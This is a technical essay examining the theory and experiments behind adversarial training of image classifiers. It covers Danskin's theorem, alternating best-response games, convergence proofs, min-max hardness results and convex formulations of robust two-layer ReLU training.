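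Their better evidence is that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, which makes it unlikely that harmful steps dominated. It doesn't show that such steps were rare, because the zigzag above also makes progress over ten steps, and because the training curves show the loss only at the perturbations PGD found, which may be lower than the robust loss. On CIFAR-10, the loss dropped sharply whenever the researchers reduced the learning rate. Near-ties would produce such drops, but so does the ordinary noise of training on small batches.

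### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues based a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), on the correct reading of the theorem. DDi computes many maximisers instead of one and uses their gradients to look for a direction that lowers the robust loss. Latorre, writing as Latorre Gomez (2023) in *Robust Training and Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, describes it as the first theoretically correct descent method for adversarial training.

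The researchers compared DDi with PGD training on a synthetic problem and on CIFAR-10. On the synthetic problem, DDi found better directions. On CIFAR-10, the network's robustness rose more steeply early in training with DDi, and training was more stable. According to Cevher's talk, the main CIFAR-10 comparison used a setting that the theory covers, so it left out ReLUs, momentum (which mixes earlier gradients into each step) and batch normalisation (which rescales a network's internal values using statistics from the current batch).

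This restriction is significant because most image classifiers use ReLUs and batch normalisation. Latorre and colleagues admit that PGD training still does better on networks with both, and that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher, a co-author, writes in the lecture slides that the lack of descent "does not seem to matter" in practice.

The ten-step example suggests one possible reason. Successive steps can use different perturbations, so ordinary training may build up a useful combination of them without computing it explicitly. Any method that needs many maximisers per update also has to run more attacks, and if DDi's main benefit is to avoid a few bad steps, the extra computation may not be worth it.

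DDi is also limited by the weaknesses of the attack, because the theorem requires global maximisers and PGD may not find any. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, warn that a substantially suboptimal perturbation can make the parameter update misleading. Combining several such perturbations doesn't fix this, because the worst one may not be among them.

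So the corollary is false, which weakens a popular justification for adversarial training. But I don't expect this error to explain much of the robustness gap in real networks.

### When the trainer reacts fully to each attack

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies a different way for training to fail, treating it as a game in which an attacker and a trainer alternate best responses. The attacker finds the worst perturbation of every example for the current classifier. The trainer then finds the classifier with the lowest loss on those perturbed examples.

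Balcan and colleagues use a linear classifier, so the attacker's best response has the exact formula from the first section. The trainer minimises the average hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x), plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² on large weights. Each feature xᵢ has mean μᵢ for label +1 and −μᵢ for label −1, and the features are independent given the label. They call a feature non-robust if |μᵢ| is at most ε, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its average relation to the label.

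Take a classifier with a single weak feature that always equals 0.1 times the label, and let ε = 0.3 and λ = 1. If an attack changes the feature to m times the label, the trainer's loss is 1 − wm + w²/2 as long as wm is below 1, and the best weight is w = m. Training on clean examples therefore gives w = 0.1. The game then goes as follows:

1. The weight is positive, so the attacker shifts the feature by 0.3 against the label. It now equals −0.2 times the label, and the trainer's best weight is −0.2.
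2. The weight is negative, so the attacker shifts the feature by 0.3 the other way. It now equals 0.4 times the label, and the trainer's best weight is 0.4.
3. The weight is positive again, so the attack from the first round returns, and the trainer goes back to −0.2.

The weight alternates between −0.2 and 0.4 forever. The robust loss, 1 − 0.1w + 0.3|w| + w²/2, is lowest at w = 0, where it equals 1. The loss is 1.10 at w = −0.2 and 1.16 at w = 0.4, both higher than the 1.025 of the classifier trained on clean examples, so the adversarial training made the classifier less robust.

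By the general theorem, a positive weight on a non-robust feature in one round becomes zero or negative in the next, and a negative weight becomes zero or positive. The weight could therefore still settle at zero. Balcan and colleagues rule this out for data with one robust feature and many weak ones, provided that ε is more than twice the mean of each weak feature, the variances are bounded, and both the number of weak features and λ are large enough. Many weak features together can predict the label very well, so the trainer keeps using them even though the next attack will reverse them.

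The game does have a stable outcome, called a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. In the one-feature example, the attacker shifts the feature by just 0.1 against the label, which makes it zero for every data point. The trainer's best weight is then zero, and at that weight no other shift helps the attacker. Balcan and colleagues prove that their game always has an equilibrium and that every equilibrium gives the same classifier, with zero weight on all the non-robust features.

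At this equilibrium too, where w = 0, all the allowed perturbations give the same loss, but the gradient of the loss with respect to w ranges from −0.4 to 0.2 depending on the perturbation. The equilibrium perturbation is the one that makes this gradient zero, and an attacker who only maximises the loss has no reason to pick it over the others.

In the one-feature example, training fails because the trainer changes the weight too much in response to a perturbation that is no longer the worst one after the weight changes sign. Both players solve their own problems exactly, and non-convexity does not cause the failure. Balcan and colleagues note that their game is not convex-concave in general, since the hinge loss is not concave in the perturbation. But in this example the hinge never reaches its flat part, so the loss is convex in the weight and linear in the perturbation.

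Small gradient steps avoid most of this. If training starts again from w = 0.1 but takes a single step with a learning rate of 0.01 after each attack, the weight's gradient is 0.2 + w while the weight is positive, so the weight shrinks gradually and reaches zero after about 40 steps. It then jumps back and forth across zero but stays within about 0.004 of it, and the robust loss stays below 1.001.

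The experimental results are consistent with this analysis. On synthetic data with about 2,000 weak features and one robust feature that matched the label 70% of the time, alternating training reached 100% accuracy on clean examples and 0% robust accuracy. A method that Balcan and colleagues call optimal adversarial training, which minimises the exact robust loss directly, reached 70% on both.

They also trained linear classifiers to tell 0s from 1s on MNIST, with ε = 64/255 and five gradient steps per attack. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 20% with alternating training and about 80% with the direct method. With only one gradient step per attack, the two methods performed about equally well. Alternating training's robust accuracy was about 10 points lower with two steps than with one, and almost 20 points lower with three.

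Danskin's theorem explains the one-step result, which Balcan and colleagues found surprising. As long as no weight is exactly zero, the gradient at the worst perturbation equals the gradient of the robust loss, so the first step is the same in both methods. Later steps differ because alternating training keeps using the old perturbations. Standard PGD training computes new perturbations before every parameter step, so it is much closer to the one-step case than to the full best responses in Balcan and colleagues' theorem.

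## What convergence theorems prove and what they assume

The counterexamples show that adversarial training can fail, but they don't establish whether it succeeds under reasonable conditions. Several groups have proved that it converges under various assumptions. No practical attack solves the inner problem exactly, so some of these proofs need a measure of how close the attack comes to the exact solution.

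### Measuring the attack's progress

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. If the attack has reached a perturbation δ̂, then

FOSC(δ̂) = max over δ in S of (δ − δ̂) · ∇ₓL(θ, x + δ̂, y)

This is how much the loss could still rise inside the perturbation set if its slope stayed the same as at δ̂. For the ℓ∞ box, the maximum is at the corner that the signs of the gradient point to, so

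FOSC(δ̂) = ε‖∇ₓL‖₁ − δ̂ · ∇ₓL

with both gradients taken at x + δ̂. FOSC is never negative. It is zero if the gradient is zero, or if every pixel with a non-zero gradient has already reached the uphill end of its range. A gradient attack can then make no further first-order progress.

Wang and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 test images with 10-step PGD and sorted the results into 20 groups by FOSC value, from 0 to 0.1. The groups with lower FOSC had higher losses and lower accuracy, so FOSC gives some indication of an attack's strength.

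It doesn't certify a global maximum, though. The two-ReLU network from the first section has a local maximiser of the loss at δ = −1 and the global one at δ = 1. If the loss is minus the margin, its slope inside the box is −0.5 next to the first point and 2.5 next to the second. With ε = 1, this gives

FOSC(−1) = 0.5 − (−1)(−0.5) = 0

FOSC(1) = 2.5 − (1)(2.5) = 0

FOSC is also zero at a minimum of the loss inside the box and wherever dead ReLUs make the gradient zero, so it can't detect gradient masking caused by zero gradients.

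FOSC is much more informative when the loss is concave. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so if FOSC is 0.01, the loss is within 0.01 of its global maximum.

### Wang and colleagues' theorem

The theorem covers a training run of T parameter steps in which every attack reaches a FOSC of at most τ. It makes three assumptions:

- The gradients of the loss change gradually. In particular, moving the input by a distance r changes the gradient with respect to θ by at most L·r. (L is a constant here, not the loss function.)
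- The loss is strongly concave in the input over the whole perturbation set. This means that it curves downward in every direction at a rate of at least μ > 0.
- The noise from training on random batches has a variance of at most σ².

With a suitable learning rate and a large enough T, the theorem then says that

average over the T steps of E‖∇φ(θ)‖² ≤ 4σ√(MΔ/T) + 2L²τ/μ

where φ is the robust loss averaged over the training images, Δ is the gap between its starting value and its lowest value, and M limits how fast its gradient can change. The first term shrinks like 1/√T. The second is a floor that longer training does not lower.

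The floor comes from the attack's error:

1. A strongly concave loss has only one maximiser, so there are no ties, and Danskin's theorem gives the gradient of the robust loss.
2. An attack that reaches a FOSC of τ ends within a distance √(τ/μ) of that maximiser.
3. The parameter gradient at the attack's endpoint is therefore wrong by at most L√(τ/μ).
4. Descent with slightly wrong gradients still makes progress until the true gradient is about as small as the error.

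With L = 10, μ = 1 and τ = 0.01, the attack ends within 0.1 of the worst perturbation, and the parameter gradient is off by at most 1. The bound on the squared gradient norm never falls below 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 2, so no amount of training guarantees a gradient norm below about 1.4. Guaranteeing a norm of 0.1 would require τ = 0.00005.

A small gradient also doesn't imply a low robust loss. The two-weight network from the first section has a gradient of zero at (0, 0), where its robust loss is far above the minimum. Wang and colleagues write that their algorithm can find a robust model if the floor is low enough, but the theorem only guarantees parameters where the gradient of the robust loss is small. The bound is on an average over all the steps, so the gradient could still be large for the final network.

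### Is the loss strongly concave?

Strong concavity implies a single maximiser, but restarts of PGD end at many perturbations that are far apart. This could mean that the runs stopped before reaching the maximum. However, Mądry and colleagues also found that the loss dipped between such endpoints, which a concave loss cannot do.

A strongly concave loss would have to be higher halfway between two perturbations than the average of its values at those perturbations. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, two random perturbations in the CIFAR-10 box are about 1.4 apart. At that distance, with μ = 1, the midpoint loss would have to exceed the average by at least 0.25.

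For ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy, the assumption is false for every choice of weights. Around almost every input there is a region in which no ReLU switches on or off, so the network's output scores are linear in the input. The cross-entropy of linear scores is convex, so the loss in that region curves upward or not at all.

The same argument applies to linear classifiers, yet PGD still finds the exact worst case for them. Training can therefore work without the strong concavity that the proof assumes. The theorem provides very little evidence about whether training works for image networks.

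### Concavity from a penalty

To justify the assumption, Wang and colleagues refer to earlier work, including Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. Sinha and colleagues do obtain strong concavity, but for a different inner problem. They replace the hard limit on the perturbation with a price for distance:

max over δ of [ L(θ, x + δ, y) − (γ/2)‖δ‖² ]

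The penalty subtracts γ from the curvature of the loss in every direction. If the loss's upward curvature never exceeds some constant C, then any γ greater than C makes the penalised loss strongly concave, with μ = γ − C. Gradient ascent then quickly approaches the global maximum. Sinha and colleagues proved that training on these perturbations approaches a stationary point of the penalised problem at the usual 1/√T rate, again with a floor that depends on the attack's error.

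Wang and colleagues adapted this proof to the box, where no penalty cancels the upward curvature, so Sinha and colleagues' argument doesn't establish the assumption there.

The penalty guarantees concavity only for small perturbations because γ has to exceed the largest upward curvature anywhere. Suppose the loss rises in a straight line with slope 1 near an image, but elsewhere curves upward with a second derivative of 4. The guarantee requires γ > 4. Near the image, the attacker stops when the penalty's slope, γδ, equals the loss's slope, so δ = 1/γ, which is less than 0.25. To train against a perturbation of 0.5, we would need γ = 2, which is too low to ensure concavity.

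ReLU networks are excluded because their kinks have no finite curvature. Sinha and colleagues proved that finding the worst perturbation for a ReLU network is NP-hard, and recommended smooth units such as the exponential linear unit (ELU) instead. They trained an MNIST network with ELUs and found the penalised loss strongly concave for 98% of the training images, so the condition nearly held for this network and penalty.

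The method also gives an upper bound on the loss, which PGD cannot do. For any perturbation of length at most r, the penalty subtracts at most γr²/2, so no attack within that limit can raise the loss above the penalised maximum plus γr²/2. This extra term grows with r², so the bound becomes less useful for large perturbations.

In the experiments, Sinha and colleagues' method matched or beat PGD training against imperceptible attacks and did worse against large ones. They point out that when γ is small, their method is a heuristic like the other methods. The usual MNIST benchmark uses a large attack. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 8.4, while the average MNIST image has length 9.2.

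### Very wide networks

In *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved convergence without assuming concavity. They used the fact that a very wide network is almost linear in its parameters while they stay close to their random starting values. For the usual losses, this makes the training loss on any fixed set of perturbed images almost convex in the parameters.

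They then treated training as a repeated game in which the attack picks new perturbed images before each step. When the losses are convex, online learning theory guarantees that gradient descent does nearly as well, on average, as the best fixed parameters would have done on the same images. The loss of those fixed parameters cannot exceed their robust loss, whatever images the attack picks. So at some point in training, the loss under attack comes within a chosen tolerance κ of the lowest robust loss near the starting parameters.

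This argument works for any attack, even a very poor one, but it bounds the loss only under the attack used in training. Gao and colleagues explicitly allow an "attack" that leaves every image unchanged. In that case, the theorem describes ordinary training and guarantees nothing about robustness. It would also apply to FGSM training, which left Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks with zero accuracy under PGD. The theorem would bound the true robust loss only if the attack always found the global maximum.

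The required width is also very large. For a ReLU network with H layers whose parameters may move a distance proportional to R, it grows like R⁹H¹⁶/κ⁷. With R = 1, H = 2 and κ = 0.1, this is about 6.6 × 10¹¹ units per layer, times an unknown constant.

A low loss also requires that a robust network exists with weights near their starting values. Gao and colleagues proved that one does for two-layer networks, under an assumption about what such networks can express. But in the case where they calculated the required width explicitly, it grows exponentially with the input dimension.

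Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, removed the exponential dependence on the number of inputs for two-layer ReLU networks. They assume that the attack stays within an ℓ2 ball of radius r and that any two training images, scaled to length 1, are at least a distance D apart. The width then has to grow polynomially with the number of inputs and with

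(n/κ)^(1/s), where s = D(D − 2r)

for n training images. Zhang and colleagues give D ≈ 1.22 for random points and say that r is usually at most 0.05. In that case s is about 1.4 and the exponent is below 1. But the width depends heavily on the separation. If the closest two of 50,000 images were only 0.3 apart, s would be 0.06, and with κ = 0.1 the expression would be about 10⁹⁵. On a sample of 500 CIFAR-10 training images, Zhang and colleagues found that few had a very close neighbour. They suggest excluding those few and accepting the errors on them.

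In practice, network weights also don't stay near their starting values. For example, the nearly empty first layer of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network is far from a random start. These theorems don't explain how the attack would find the worst perturbation either. Deng and colleagues' result for wide random networks holds only for perturbations within a radius that shrinks like 1/(log m)² as the width m grows.

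Both wide-network results concern only training images. To prove that a robust network exists, Zhang and colleagues construct a function that works like a lookup table, comparing an input with every training image and returning the label of any image that is close enough. The function is robust to every allowed perturbation of the training images, but it returns roughly zero for an input far from all of them. Training may well find a better network, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Gao and colleagues leave robustness on new images as an open question, and note that extra capacity seems to help much less there than on training data.

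Robust fitting provably requires more capacity than ordinary fitting. Capacity here means VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. A class that can robustly fit any n well-separated points with d inputs each needs a VC dimension of at least order n·d, while ordinary fitting needs at most about n log n. For CIFAR-10, ignoring constants, these bounds are about 150 million and 540,000. Real images don't have arbitrary labels, so fitting them robustly may require much less capacity.

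### How hard minimax problems are in general

Without convenient structure, finding the parameters with the lowest robust loss may be too ambitious a goal. Complexity theorists usually study a more modest one, the first-order Nash equilibrium, where neither player can make first-order progress while the other is held fixed. For the attacker, this is equivalent to a FOSC close to zero, so reaching an equilibrium would not prove that the model is robust.

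Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) proved in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* that an approximate equilibrium always exists for smooth objectives but is PPAD-hard to find. PPAD is a class of search problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist. Its hardest problems include finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for them.

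The 2020 proof relies on coupled constraints, meaning that one player's choice limits what the other may choose. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that such constraints make the problem PPAD-hard even for a bilinear objective, which is linear in each player's variables, although a bilinear problem with separate constraints is convex-concave and easy. The constraints in adversarial training are separate, because the box around an image doesn't depend on θ, so the 2020 result didn't directly apply to it.

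Work from 2026 has largely closed this gap. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have proved PPAD-hardness with separate constraints, even for quadratic objectives, but those proofs need many variables. The paper itself proves hardness with just one variable per player, each between 0 and 1. Its result is weaker in one respect, because it shows hardness for CLS, a class contained in PPAD.

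They also proved that, in the worst case, a deterministic algorithm that can only query the objective and its gradient needs at least on the order of 1/√a queries to reach an accuracy of a. Making a 100 times smaller then takes about ten times as many queries, whereas an efficient algorithm would need only a few more. With two variables, this matters only at very high accuracy, since a grid search would be good enough for an accuracy of 0.01.

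These are all worst-case results, showing that no efficient algorithm can solve every problem in a class unless PPAD or CLS turns out to be easy. Kalavasis and colleagues prove this by building an objective whose slopes encode paths through a huge graph, so that finding an equilibrium means finding the end of a path. Nothing suggests that the loss of an image classifier has this structure. Minimising a general non-convex function is also hard in the worst case, yet ordinary training of neural networks usually reaches a low loss. The hardness results do rule out a convergence theorem that assumes only smoothness and guarantees an efficient solution to every problem.

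### Algorithms that need extra structure

One common condition is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) inequality, which requires the attacker's gradient to be large whenever the loss is far below its maximum:

½‖gradient‖² ≥ μ · (maximum loss − current loss)

With μ = 1, the loss gradient has a norm of at least 1 at any perturbation whose loss is 0.5 below the maximum. The loss can have several global maximisers, but no lower local maxima where the attack could get stuck.

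*Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (Ha, 2026) studies an algorithm that takes one noisy ascent step for each descent step under the PŁ condition. The algorithm can approach a stationary point of the robust loss, but it can fail if the ascent steps are too small relative to the descent steps. The ratio of ascent to descent step size has to grow with the square of the problem's condition number, which is its smoothness constant divided by μ. With a condition number of 100, the ascent steps have to be on the order of 10,000 times larger than the descent steps. PGD training instead takes several ascent steps per descent step, and Ha cites an earlier proof that this also works under the PŁ condition.

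Adversarial training doesn't meet these conditions in general. Ha's attacker has no perturbation limit, so the cross-entropy of even a linear classifier can grow without a maximum. A network with masked gradients violates the inequality because its gradient can be zero where the loss is far below the maximum.

Lu and Wang (2025), in *A first-order method for constrained nonconvex-nonconcave minimax optimization*, allow constraints on the attacker and require a similar condition, the Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz inequality, only for perturbations whose loss is already close to the maximum, so the loss can have lower peaks elsewhere. This assumption is more realistic, but it helps only if the attack starts with a loss near the maximum, and finding such a starting point is the original difficulty with PGD. The inequality must also hold with the same constants for all values of θ, which is not known to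 be true of neural-network training.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex–nonconcave minimax problems*, avoid assuming conditions under which hill climbing succeeds by covering the perturbation set with sample points. They replace the loss at each sample with a guaranteed lower bound on the loss after one gradient step from that sample. If every perturbation is within distance β of some sample, the error in the robust loss is at most proportional to β², compared with β for plain sampling.

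This bounds the global maximum, but it requires a twice-differentiable loss, which ReLU networks don't have. The number of samples is a bigger obstacle. Halving β in d dimensions takes roughly 2ᵈ times as many samples, or about 10⁹²⁵ times as many for a CIFAR-10 image. Luo and colleagues tested the method on a toy problem and on robust logistic regression with two small datasets.

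## Small networks for which the right answer can be computed

A training run's loss curve doesn't show how far the final network is from the best possible one. Measuring that gap requires a known answer, which could be the lowest robust loss that any network of the same kind can reach, or the true worst input perturbation for a trained network. For some small ReLU networks, researchers can compute one of these exactly or approximate it closely enough to reveal a failure.

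Bai, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training*, replaced the whole minimax problem with a convex program, which a standard solver can minimise globally. They compared the result with PGD training on the same data.

### From a network to a convex program

Their network has a single layer of ReLUs and one output, whose sign gives the class:

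f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ · ReLU(uⱼ·x)

The training loss is non-convex because each ReLU can switch on or off as its weights uⱼ change, and because the output multiplies αⱼ by uⱼ. Bai and colleagues build on a theorem by Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen that avoids both problems.

We can remove the switching by listing the activation patterns in advance. A unit's activation pattern records which of the n training images switch it on. There are finitely many patterns, so the program can assign separate weights u to each one and constrain those weights to produce that pattern. The pattern then determines whether the unit outputs u·x or zero on each training image.

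The product disappears if we treat α·u as a single unknown vector. Write vᵢ for this vector when α is positive. When α is negative, write wᵢ for |α|·u and subtract it. The output on training image xₖ becomes

f(xₖ) = Σᵢ dᵢₖ · xₖ·(vᵢ − wᵢ)

where dᵢₖ is 1 if pattern i has the unit on for image k, and 0 otherwise. This is linear in the unknowns, so the hinge loss and the squared loss are both convex in them. Keeping to the pattern is a linear constraint: xₖ·vᵢ must be at least zero where the unit is on and at most zero where it is off, and the same goes for wᵢ.

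In the two-weight network from the first section, gradient descent gets stuck at (0, 0). As a function of v = w₁w₂, the same robust loss is (|v − 1| + 0.1|v|)², which is convex and decreases from v = 0 to its minimum at v = 1.

Training usually adds a penalty of (β/2)(‖u‖² + α²) on large weights. The smallest penalty over all ways to split v into α and u is β‖v‖, which is also convex. By Pilanci and Ergen's theorem, the convex program has the same minimum as the original training problem if the network has at least as many hidden units as the convex solution uses. Some optimal solution uses at most n + 1 hidden units.

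The program can have too many patterns to include them all. Bai and colleagues' main experiment uses 600 small images with 147 inputs each, for which their formula gives an upper bound of about 10¹⁵⁶ patterns. They therefore draw random weight vectors, record the patterns these produce, and solve the program using only those patterns.

They prove that if the sample contains at least (n + 1)/(ψξ) − 1 patterns, where n is the number of training examples, then with probability at least 1 − ξ, the chance that one more random pattern would lower the loss is at most ψ. Since ψ and ξ are at most 1, this requires at least n patterns. The image experiment used only 36 patterns for 600 images, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Even with enough patterns, the theorem doesn't directly bound the distance to the full program's minimum. The best support for sampling is a test of ordinary training on 40 random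 points in the plane. Using more than 128 patterns hardly improved the loss, which varied little across 15 repeats.

### Constraints that hold for every allowed perturbation

An attacker who moves an image can switch hidden units on or off, and the program's formula for the output is then wrong. To prevent this, Bai and colleagues require every unit to keep its pattern throughout the box around every training image. As with a linear classifier, a perturbation can change v·x by at most ε‖v‖₁, so the constraints become

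xₖ·vᵢ ≥ ε‖vᵢ‖₁ where the unit is on

−xₖ·vᵢ ≥ ε‖vᵢ‖₁ where it is off

and likewise for wᵢ. These constraints are still convex. A unit with the weights of the first section's linear classifier, for example, would satisfy them for the input used there at ε = 0.1 but not at ε = 0.3.

If no unit switches inside a box, the network is linear there, and the exact formula for linear classifiers applies. Let sₖ be the sum of vᵢ − wᵢ over the patterns that are on for image k. The worst hinge loss on that image is then

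max(0, 1 − yₖ·(xₖ·sₖ) + ε‖sₖ‖₁)

The program minimises the average of this plus the weight penalty, with no attack in the loop.

Its minimum is an upper bound on the minimum of the original problem:

1. Every solution of the program corresponds to an actual network.
2. No unit in that network switches inside a training box, so the formula gives the network's true robust loss on the training images.
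3. The best possible network is at least as good as this one.

The bound may be loose because the program excludes every network in which a unit switches inside a box. In *Practical Convex Formulations of One-hidden-layer Neural Network Adversarial Training*, Bai, Gautam and colleagues attribute the whole gap to this exclusion, since the inner maximisation is exact. Sampling the patterns excludes still more networks. With one input, for example, a unit can switch only outside all the boxes. If many boxes overlap in a chain, the network must be a straight line along the whole chain, even if a bend would classify the examples better.

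### Where the decision boundaries ran

*Efficient Global Optimization of Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) gives the clearest picture. It plots the decision boundaries that four training methods produce on 34 random points in the plane, at four strengths of the weight penalty. The points have coordinates between −2 and 2, and ε = 0.08.

Both methods that trained on clean points learned boundaries that separated the points but cut through some of the boxes. The boundary from ordinary gradient training was nearly straight and passed very close to one of the positive points. The convex version's boundary was slightly more complicated.

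The robust convex program separated all the boxes when β was 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻³. PGD training separated most of them, but at all three settings its boundary cut through the box near (1, −1). At β = 10⁻² the penalty smoothed the boundaries of both robust methods.

The convex solution proves that a one-hidden-layer network could separate all the boxes. If the network trained with PGD had as many hidden units, lack of capacity can't explain its failure. Bai and colleagues think the likely cause is "worse convergence due to the non-convexity".

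That is plausible, but the plot doesn't show which half of the minimax problem went wrong. Their PGD starts from the clean point instead of a random one, so it might have missed the part of the box on the wrong side of the boundary, or it might have found that part every time while the parameter updates failed to move the boundary. Checking a fine grid of points in that box would show which happened.

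### Images and medical records

For a more realistic test, Bai and colleagues used 600 CIFAR-10 images of birds and ships, each shrunk to 147 numbers. They set ε = 10 and used networks with at most 72 hidden units. PGD took 40 steps of size ε/30. The table shows averages over seven runs. The objective is the training loss plus the weight penalty.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Objective |
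|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, clean images | 79.6% | 45.6% | 0.315 |
| Convex, clean images | 81.0% | 0.4% | 0.007 |
| Gradient, FGSM | 75.3% | 61.0% | 0.837 |
| Gradient, PGD | 76.6% | 62.4% | 0.822 |
| Convex, robust | 78.4% | 66.8% | 0.651 |

The robust convex program beat PGD training by 4.4 points under PGD attack and 1.8 points on clean images. Both models' accuracies under attack are upper bounds on their true robust accuracies, because the program's guarantee covers only the training images.

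The objectives are more informative than the accuracies. The convex solution is an actual network of the same kind, and no attack can raise its objective on the training images above 0.651. PGD training ended at 0.822, which is 0.17 higher. If 0.822 is the loss at the perturbations PGD found, as in ordinary PGD training, the network's true robust loss could be higher still, and the gap larger. A shortfall like this can't be detected using the convergence theorems in the previous section.

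Bai and colleagues also write that gradient methods are very sensitive to their starting point and settings. Their table supports this for FGSM training, whose accuracy under PGD had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across the seven runs. For PGD training it was only 0.2 points, less than the convex program's 0.5. PGD training fell short by about the same amount every time, which doesn't look like bad luck with the starting weights. (The 2022 paper does mention that PGD training sometimes oscillated.)

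The ranking of the objectives reverses on the second dataset, which contains records of breast masses seen in mammograms, with 581 training examples, five features each, and ε = 0.12. Over 20 runs, PGD training reached an average objective of 0.696, compared with 0.966 for the robust convex program. A network that always outputs zero has a hinge loss of 1, so the convex solution was barely better than such a network.

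Excluding networks whose units switch inside a box therefore raised the loss more here than any difficulty PGD training had with non-convexity. With only five dimensions, the boxes probably overlap a lot, which leaves little room for units to switch outside them. Yet the convex network was slightly more accurate under PGD (75.7% against 74.0%). This is possible because accuracy depends only on the sign of the output, while the hinge loss stays near 1 whenever the outputs are close to zero. The convex program was also faster, taking 38 seconds compared with 143 for PGD training.

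### Is non-convexity to blame?

Bai and colleagues correctly conclude from the bird and ship images that gradient training failed to find the best network. Blaming the failure on the non-convexity of adversarial training is harder to justify, because their method changes several things at once. It replaces PGD with an exact formula and gradient descent with a convex solver. It also considers only networks whose units don't switch inside the training boxes, and only a sample of the activation patterns.

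The convex network's loss is at most 0.651 under every attack, including PGD, so it has a lower loss than the PGD-trained network even when both are measured with PGD. Perturbations that PGD missed therefore can't fully explain the PGD-trained network's higher loss. The parameter updates also left in place a lot of loss that PGD could measure.

But gradient descent can fall short without getting stuck at a bad local minimum. It may need more steps or a better learning rate, and Ribeiro and colleagues found it slow even on the convex robust loss of linear models. In the table's two clean-training rows, which involve no attack, gradient training stopped at 0.315 while the convex program reached 0.007. That gap is larger than the adversarial one. A poorly tuned gradient baseline would explain both gaps, so this possibility is hard to dismiss.

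A cleaner experiment would solve the robust convex program twice, with the same sampled patterns and constraints. One run would use a convex solver on v and w, and the other gradient descent on the original weights α and u. Both runs would use the exact formula instead of the attack, so any difference would come from the choice of variables and the optimization method. If the gradient run kept improving with more steps, slow convergence would be the problem. If it levelled off at different losses from different starting points, that would be good evidence of bad local minima.

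To test the attack separately, researchers could repeat the training on the 34 points in the plane, using grid search instead of PGD to find the worst perturbation in each box. If the boundary still cut through the box near (1, −1), the PGD attack would not be responsible. They could also start PGD training from the convex solution. If the network stayed robust, that would show that gradient training can keep a good solution it couldn't find by itself.

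A method described on Mila's *chao yin* page comes close to isolating the parameter updates. It takes a trained shallow network and solves a convex problem whose solution is at least as good as that network. But the problem's objective limits how quickly the output can change with the input, and it would have to use the robust loss instead to answer this question.

Bai and colleagues compare PGD training with two older methods that also train the parameters by gradient descent but replace the attack with a convex upper bound on the worst-case loss. On the bird and ship images, networks trained with the older methods had 58.7% and 40.5% accuracy under PGD attack, compared with 62.4% for PGD training. Replacing an attack that might miss the worst case didn't help here, but that could be because the bounds were very loose.

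### Faster solvers

Convex training can't replace PGD training on ordinary image networks unless it needs much less computation. Bai and colleagues developed a faster algorithm based on the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits the program into simpler parts and solves them in turn. For the squared loss, the slowest step is solving a system of linear equations whose matrix never changes. The algorithm factorises this matrix once and reuses the result, so the computation per iteration grows with the square of the problem size instead of the cube.

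They tested it on clean MNIST images of 2s and 8s, using 11,809 training images and 24 patterns. Ten iterations took 802 seconds and reached 98.90% test accuracy. Gradient training reached 98.86% in 74 seconds, while a general-purpose convex solver took 14,879 seconds.

The general-purpose solver reached the lowest training loss, 1.1, compared with 223 for ADMM and 422 for gradient training. But its test accuracy was only 71.0%, which Bai and colleagues attribute to overfitting. ADMM is guaranteed to approach the program's global minimum eventually, but it did well on the test images because it was stopped far short of that minimum. Similarly, the convex network trained on clean images of birds and ships had almost the lowest possible loss, yet PGD fooled it on nearly every image. Solving the training problem better may therefore do little to improve robustness on new images.

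Other researchers have studied convex training without an attacker. *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Mishkin et al.) scaled it to image classification on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Prakhya, Birdal and Yurtsever, 2025) rewrote the training of infinitely wide two-layer networks as a completely positive program, which is convex but can still be very hard to solve.

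### The true worst case for a finished network

Exact verification works on a finished network, whatever method trained it. The two-ReLU network from the first section shows the basic idea. One of its ReLUs is on for every allowed δ. The other can be on or off, which leaves two cases:

- When it is off, δ is at most 0.4 and the margin is 1 + 0.5δ. The lowest value is 0.5, at δ = −1.
- When it is on, δ is at least 0.4 and the margin is 2.2 − 2.5δ. The lowest value is −0.3, at δ = 1.

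The true worst case is the lower of the two, −0.3. Each additional unit that can switch may double the number of cases, so the computation required grows quickly. Bai and colleagues' robust constraints avoid this growth on the training images by preventing units from switching.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used a verifier called Reluplex to find the smallest perturbation that changes a network's answer. Reluplex either proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance or returns one. Repeating this in a binary search over distances finds the smallest distance to within 0.001.

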